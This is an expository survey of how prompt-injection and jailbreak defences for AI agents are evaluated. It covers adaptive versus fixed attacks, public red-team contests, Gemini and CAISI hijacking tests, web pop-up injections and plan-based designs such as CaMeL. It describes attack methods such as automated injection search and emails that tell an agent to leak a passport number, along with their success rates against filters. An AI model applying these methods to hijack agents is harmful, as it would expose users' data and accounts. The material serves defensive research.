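An automated attack needs an automatic score, and it may raise that score without achieving the attacker's goal. In the tests of StruQ, the attack program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to repeat it too. This reflected a general tendency of language models, not a weakness in StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In the contest, human judges handled appeals because AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong.

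Faulty scoring can also make a system look less secure than it is. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent uses a tool controlled by the attacker. The benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

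Grading errors matter more when the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. With one attempt per task, these errors add about one percentage point to the measured attack success rate. If the attacker has ten attempts per task and stops at the first reported success, independent errors could add almost ten points.

### A contest against defended email assistants

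The attacks in AgentDojo come from a few templates. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more varied set, collected through a public contest run by Microsoft and others. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases. Each submission was an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant would read it. Participants tried to make the assistant send an email the user had not asked for, with the required recipient and content.

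The organisers explained to participants how the defences worked. After each attempt, the organisers told them whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had detected it, whether the assistant had tried to send anything, and whether the recipient and content were correct. Participants never saw the assistant's reply or a detector's confidence score.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met every condition. Getting past a detector partly conflicted with persuading the assistant. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the submissions that detectors caught, but only 4% of those they missed.

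The share of teams that eventually succeeded is a better measure of security than the share of submissions that succeeded, which depends on how often people retry. The table gives the share of teams that beat each defence in the hardest email task with GPT-4o-mini. It also gives the number of failed attempts that successful teams typically made first, averaged over all the first-phase tasks.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before success |
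|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker, an activation probe | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not given |

The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages. They later ran the detectors on first-phase emails that had made the assistant try to send something. The text classifier caught 60% of these emails and the language-model judge caught 99.4%, yet about a third of teams got past the judge in the hardest task. A 99.4% catch rate means missing about one attack in 170, and many teams tried hundreds of times.

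MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of contest attacks succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them against it. For GPT-5, the rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks to 22.8% on the contest attacks. Nobody had adapted these attacks to either model, so the low earlier scores owed much to the benchmarks' narrow range of attack templates. MetaSecAlign's 32% is still far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached by adapting attacks to it, although the two tests used different tasks.

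For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which change helped. This phase was also shorter and had far fewer submissions, so it is unclear whether the defences would have survived a longer contest.

### The case for fixed tests and imperfect filters

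Fixed attack sets take little computing time to run, and anyone can repeat the test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports that an adaptive test of eight combinations of model and defence took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. In another study, He and colleagues ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run adaptive ones on only 40. Others often cannot repeat an adaptive test because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, researchers withhold their attack programs to prevent misuse. A developer can run a fixed set after every change to a product to check whether an old attack has started working again.

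Defenders can also object that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker too much help. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, so it could tell whether a change had brought it closer to passing. A real attacker would rarely see that score. The researchers did not repeat those tests without it, so the 71% for PIGuard and the 90% to 94% for the other filters may overstate what a real attacker would achieve.

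Less feedback probably slows attackers without stopping them. The entrants in LLMail-Inject saw only whether a detector had caught their email, and 60% of teams still beat the text classifier in the hardest task. Bayoumi and colleagues hid a model's replies from an attacker that was trying to jailbreak it, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. Given ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker succeeded on 70 without the replies and 72 with them. When the researchers' own defence protected the model, it succeeded on 41 without the replies and 48 with them.

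A filter may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. In LLMail-Inject, 17% of teams succeeded against the combined defences, compared with 60% against the text classifier alone. But the combination wrongly flagged 10% of a sample of real Enron emails, which is too many for most offices. Needing hundreds of attempts is also little obstacle to an attacker who can practise safely on a private copy of the same assistant.

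### How defences published in 2026 test themselves

Some developers now limit their claims to what they tested. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against fixed injections. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack program, but in most configurations it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of injections for web-browsing agents, includes an adaptive test that revises injections that fail.

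Other developers attack their own defences. Bayoumi and colleagues combined Spotlighting with a reminder of the model's safety obligations and had the model check each reply before releasing it. They compared this layered defence with simpler ones on 300 harmful requests, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacking model that had ten attempts.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
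|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Spotlighting and the reminder did not differ significantly against the fixed prompts, but Spotlighting failed about twice as often once the attacker could retry. The layered defence did best on both models, but it also raised the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the models refused, from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama.

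Most of the increase in attack success came from having more attempts, since the attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts. But the attempts were not independent, evidently because some requests were much harder than others. If each attempt had succeeded 34% of the time regardless of the request, ten attempts would have beaten undefended Qwen on 98% of requests instead of the observed 74%.

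Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out suspected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against it. The researchers then attacked it in three stages on one group of AgentDojo tasks, using each later stage only when the earlier ones had failed. The combined success rate was 30%.

They ran the same test on PromptArmor, another defence, for which published results gave an attack success rate of 0.47%. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 8% of the time, and the total after all three stages was 75.5%. The second stage added 64 percentage points using seven new deceptive templates, before any program began revising attacks, so a better fixed list would have exposed most of PromptArmor's weakness.

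Zhang and colleagues attacked four earlier jailbreak detectors with full knowledge of how each worked. Those detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the resulting attacks, while their own detector caught 76% on one model and 85% on another. Their detector compares a prompt with known examples at every layer of the model, and its score has no exact gradient for an attacker to follow, so the attack had to use an approximation. Image defences that blocked gradients often failed once someone found a better approximation.

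He and colleagues trained their defence, RETA, to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The training data came from an attack program that they rewarded for using varied approaches. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10% of the time.

The results for the Sanitizer, Zhang and colleagues' detector and RETA all come from their developers. Researchers who re-test someone else's defence generally find it weaker than its developers reported. He and colleagues re-tested seven earlier defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on a small Qwen model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each configuration succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of that increase may be due to the choice of cases, since they ran the adaptive attacks on a subset chosen for being vulnerable.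 Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below most of the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Fixed tests overstated these defences in both studies, but the failure rates under adaptive attack differed.

New fixed cases can also change the results. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected original benchmark attacks succeeded, even without a defence. On newly written cases, the attack success rate was 17.5% without a defence, 20% with MELON and 7.5% with PromptArmor. CaMeL had the lowest rate, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with it, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

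CaMeL defends an agent without trying to recognise attacks. The agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that this approach suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next action.

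Ordinary program code can also enforce a limit that the model cannot override. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only code that checked each response before the user saw it prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether an email contains an improper request, so this result may not extend to agents that act on what they read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for defences, including CaMeL, that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker in this test knows the rules that the defence enforces and can try to persuade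 the user to approve a harmful action.

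## AI agents: attacks made for an old model and attacks built for the new one

When a company trains a new model, most of the attacks it has on hand are ones that beat the old model. These attacks usually succeed less often on the new model, and part of the drop may well be due to better security. But testers kept these attacks because they worked on the old model, so the attacks would probably do worse on any other model, even one that is no more secure.

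The clearest measurements concern agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an AI agent take a harmful action. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the latest email, which a stranger wrote and which contains instructions to send the user's passport number to an outside address. An agent that follows those instructions sends the number with the same email tool it would use for the user's own requests.

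### Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested this attack. For each scenario, the researchers wrote 2,000 conversations, each containing a different invented secret, such as a passport number. The attacker knew neither the secret nor the conversation, so one injection had to work in many conversations. The researchers used search programs to develop injections on some of the conversations, then scored the injections on 500 others.

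Three search programs generated the injections. In TAP, a language model writes and revises injections and drops the least promising. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. In every scenario, at least one program succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

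The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, pairing each with a response that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. They tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0, all involving tools that were not in this training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

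Next, they ran the search programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each program found for stealing a passport number.

| Task and search program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
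| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they "would have incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

The 18% is an average over many injections and tools, while the 94.6% is for the best injection on one task. Part of the gap therefore comes from picking the best injection, but an attacker would do that too. This also makes the table's average improvement of 47 percentage points a poor guide to security. Nearly all Beam Search attempts now fail, but an attacker on the calendar task would use TAP, whose success rate fell by only 5.4 points.

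Two tasks are not enough to tell how well the training carried over to new tools. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which might explain why TAP did so much better on the calendar, but Actor-Critic had a larger drop on the calendar (37 points) than on email (25 points). Shi and colleagues also used the same search programs to create the training data and test the model, and they say they cannot quantify its protection against other kinds of attack.

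The scores are also biased slightly upward because the researchers used the same test set to choose each program's best injection and to score it. If a program produced 20 injections, each with a true success rate of 50%, the best of them would typically score about four points too high by luck on 500 test conversations. That is small compared with most of the differences in the table.

### When the adaptive attack does worse

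An adaptive test can also give a falsely reassuring result. Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each with the three search programs, making 24 pairings. In each pairing they compared injections carried over from the undefended model with adaptive injections, which were built against the defended one. The adaptive injections did better in 15 pairings, tied in one and did worse in eight.

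The table gives the best result for any of the three programs, all on the calendar task.

| Defence | Carried-over attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
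| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

An attacker who knew about the filter for improbable text could still have sent the carried-over injection and succeeded 99.8% of the time, so the adaptive attack's 75.0% success rate shows that its search was weak. The classifier that read the retrieved text is a more serious case. Carried-over injections beat it 68.2% of the time, but a tester who ran only adaptive attacks would have reported an attack success rate of 14.8%.

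Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search program poor feedback, much as k-Winners-Take-All did for attacks on images. On the undefended model, the program's results show which changes help. On the defended model, most candidates fail in the same way, so the results give the search little guidance, even though some injections still work. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the one that succeeds more often.

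The same caution applies to the report's most encouraging result, which came from warning the model not to reveal the user's private information. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Combining the defences worked best, but the warning accounted for most of the reduction. It may also stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues add that the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may work less well against attacks with several steps.

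### Holding out tasks from the attacker

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared old and new attacks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the tests, which used AgentDojo. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

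The testers developed these attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and scored them on the remaining tasks. Someone who tries many wordings on ten tasks will find a few that happen to suit those ten, and a score on the same ten would include that luck. Classifier developers hold out test data for the same reason. The 81% estimates how often the attack works on similar tasks that the testers did not use to develop it. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about what the victim is doing.

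A score on held-out tasks measures how well an attack generalises, which matters most to an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people. The score can understate the danger to one person whose habits the attacker knows. If that person makes the same request every morning, the attacker can build an injection that only has to work on that request.

### Twenty-five attempts

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. CAISI measured this using attacks with five different goals, ranging from emailing a stranger something harmless to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, 80% succeeded at least once.

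If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, all 25 would fail only about seven times in ten billion, and the success rate would be almost exactly 100%. The shortfall shows that the chance was not the same everywhere. If pᵢ is the chance of success on one attempt in case i, and attempts within a case are independent, the expected rate after 25 attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)²⁵

over all the cases. A case with a 10% chance per attempt reaches 93% after 25 attempts, and one with a 1% chance reaches 22%. The cases that survived 25 attempts must therefore be mostly ones in which the attack almost never works.

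A made-up example gives the same averages. Suppose attacks succeed 71.25% of the time on each of four tasks and never on the fifth. The average success rate on one attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, attacks have almost always succeeded at least once on each of the first four tasks but never on the fifth, so the average is 80%. Many other combinations would also fit. The real tasks were not divided this neatly, but some did have success rates well above 57% and others far below it.

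Retrying therefore helped the attacker a great deal on some tasks and little on others. A developer needs to see the results for each task, because the tasks also differ in how much harm they do, and the 57% average gives a harmless email the same weight as a serious attack. CAISI found that attacks often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

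The 80% figure applies to an attacker who keeps sending the same injection. An attacker who rewrote it after each failure might also succeed in the cases where the original almost never worked.

### A contest against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used office and household tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

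Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when counted by scenario, since participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5. A test set collected from attacks on weak models can therefore give a strong model a nearly perfect score, even though people who attack the strong model directly can beat it. In *Insights into AI Agent Security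 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, one of the research partners, presents such contests as a way to test models that already resist known attacks.

Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This drop resembles the one from 92% to 18% in Google DeepMind's tests. The comparison has the same weakness, because the collection included attacks that participants had built for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none built for Gemini 3 Pro.

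Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the whole conversation before writing an injection, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to attacks of this kind. But the rates average over everyone's failed experiments, and a few skilled people influenced them disproportionately, so a skilled attacker could easily exceed 0.5%.

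### Web agents in late 2026

Agents that browse the web also read what is on the screen, so an attacker can put an injection in an advertisement or a pop-up. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 web pages with pop-ups that looked routine, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The button in each pop-up led to a malicious download, a false sign-in page or a page asking for permissions. Its destination was in the page's code but not visible on the screen.

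The two agents tested used the same small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. An adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a pop-up over up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action, for the three defences that had a substantial effect on the fixed pages.

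| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive | With page elements, fixed | With page elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not given | 89.3% | not given |
| SnapGuard, which checks the look and wording of the screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| ICD, which adds examples of caution to the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

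The adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on each agent, averaged over all the defences tested. Most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages, where the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time. Several of these had reduced attack success to nearly zero on older test pages whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious request. A new fixed test was enough to expose their weakness. Adapting the attack made a large difference only for SnapGuard and, on the screenshot-only agent, for DeAction and ICD.

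Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. Before retraining, the harmful action went through in 91.5% and 87.0% of runs on the two agents. Afterwards it never did. But the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. On harmless versions of the same pop-ups, its false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other. The perfect score was also measured on the fixed pages, and nobody made new attacks against the retrained detector.

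When the researchers tried their successful pages on agents built on two other open models, the agents took the harmful action 84% to 95% of the time on average. An attacker could therefore develop a page on a free model and use it against a different agent. All three models are small, so these rates may not apply to the leading commercial agents.

### What system cards report

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of new models, now give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt at hijacking an agent that operated a computer through its screen. The rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a coding test, all 200 attempts failed, so a customer who read only that result would not have known that the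 same model was vulnerable when it operated a computer.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports two tests that rank its models differently. One uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. For fairness, Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked, since some of the attacks would have been built for them.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
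|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. When attacks rarely succeed, the success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so a rate of 0.1% on one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can make thousands.

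For the other test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then gave the attacker 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new models. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before answering. The safeguard is a set of probes that look for injections in what the agent reads.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios beaten | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios beaten with probes |
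|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks and worse against the trained attacker. In the coding part of the fixed test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so their results do not contradict each other, but a customer who chose a coding agent by the fixed test would probably have chosen the wrong model.

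Part of the difference may come from how Anthropic deploys Fable 5.1. When a safety classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs in the fixed test. It could also have happened in the other test. The attacker in that test had trained on older Claude models, so Opus 4.8 might have been easier for it to attack.

The probes reduced the attack success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still beat 18 of the 40 scenarios. As in CAISI's test, the attempts were far from independent. Without probes, the success rate was 9.26% per attempt, so 200 independent attempts at each scenario would almost certainly have beaten all 40, but the attacker beat only 31.

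The test gives the attacker an unusual advantage, because the attacker was trained on the same scenarios that produced the score. Anthropic also points out that real attackers do not know the target in such detail, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But Gray Swan did not train the attacker further on the new models, and an attacker with that training might succeed more often.

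### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

All of these defences depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack, and testers can only report how often it failed against the attacks they tried. A developer can avoid relying on recognition by limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. The simplest way is to remove a tool. An agent that cannot send anything cannot email a passport number to a stranger, however persuasive the injection. The drawback is that the user can no longer ask it to send emails.

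CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the tools but prevents untrusted text from choosing which ones the agent uses. One model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved text, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from the retrieved text but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against rules about where the data may go. Shi and colleagues describe this as treating the model as an untrusted component, and recommend it in addition to training the model.

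In the Gemini email test, the user asked only for a summary, so the plan would be to fetch the email, summarise it and show the summary. Because the plan has no step that sends an email, every injection would fail, whether or not TAP found it. Nobody has to search for the most persuasive wording, because the wording has no effect on the plan. Like the certificate for the two spheres, the guarantee covers every input of a stated kind, provided that the code and the rules are correct.

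The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what the user reads. In one scenario from the contest, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an attacker injects an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A fixed plan would prevent the agent from marking the message as read. But the second model has to read the injection to write the summary, so it could still leave out the deadline.

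Rules are also harder to write when the user wants the agent to act on something in the text. If the user asks it to pay an invoice, the plan includes a payment, and the account number comes from the invoice. A rule against using account numbers from invoices would stop the agent from paying new suppliers, but without that rule a forged invoice can redirect the money. The agent could ask the user to confirm each payment, but that protects only users who check the account number.

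Other tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually does not know which files need to change, and the agent finds out by reading them. In the small test in *The Devil is in the Context*, an agent protected by CaMeL completed only about a quarter of its tasks.
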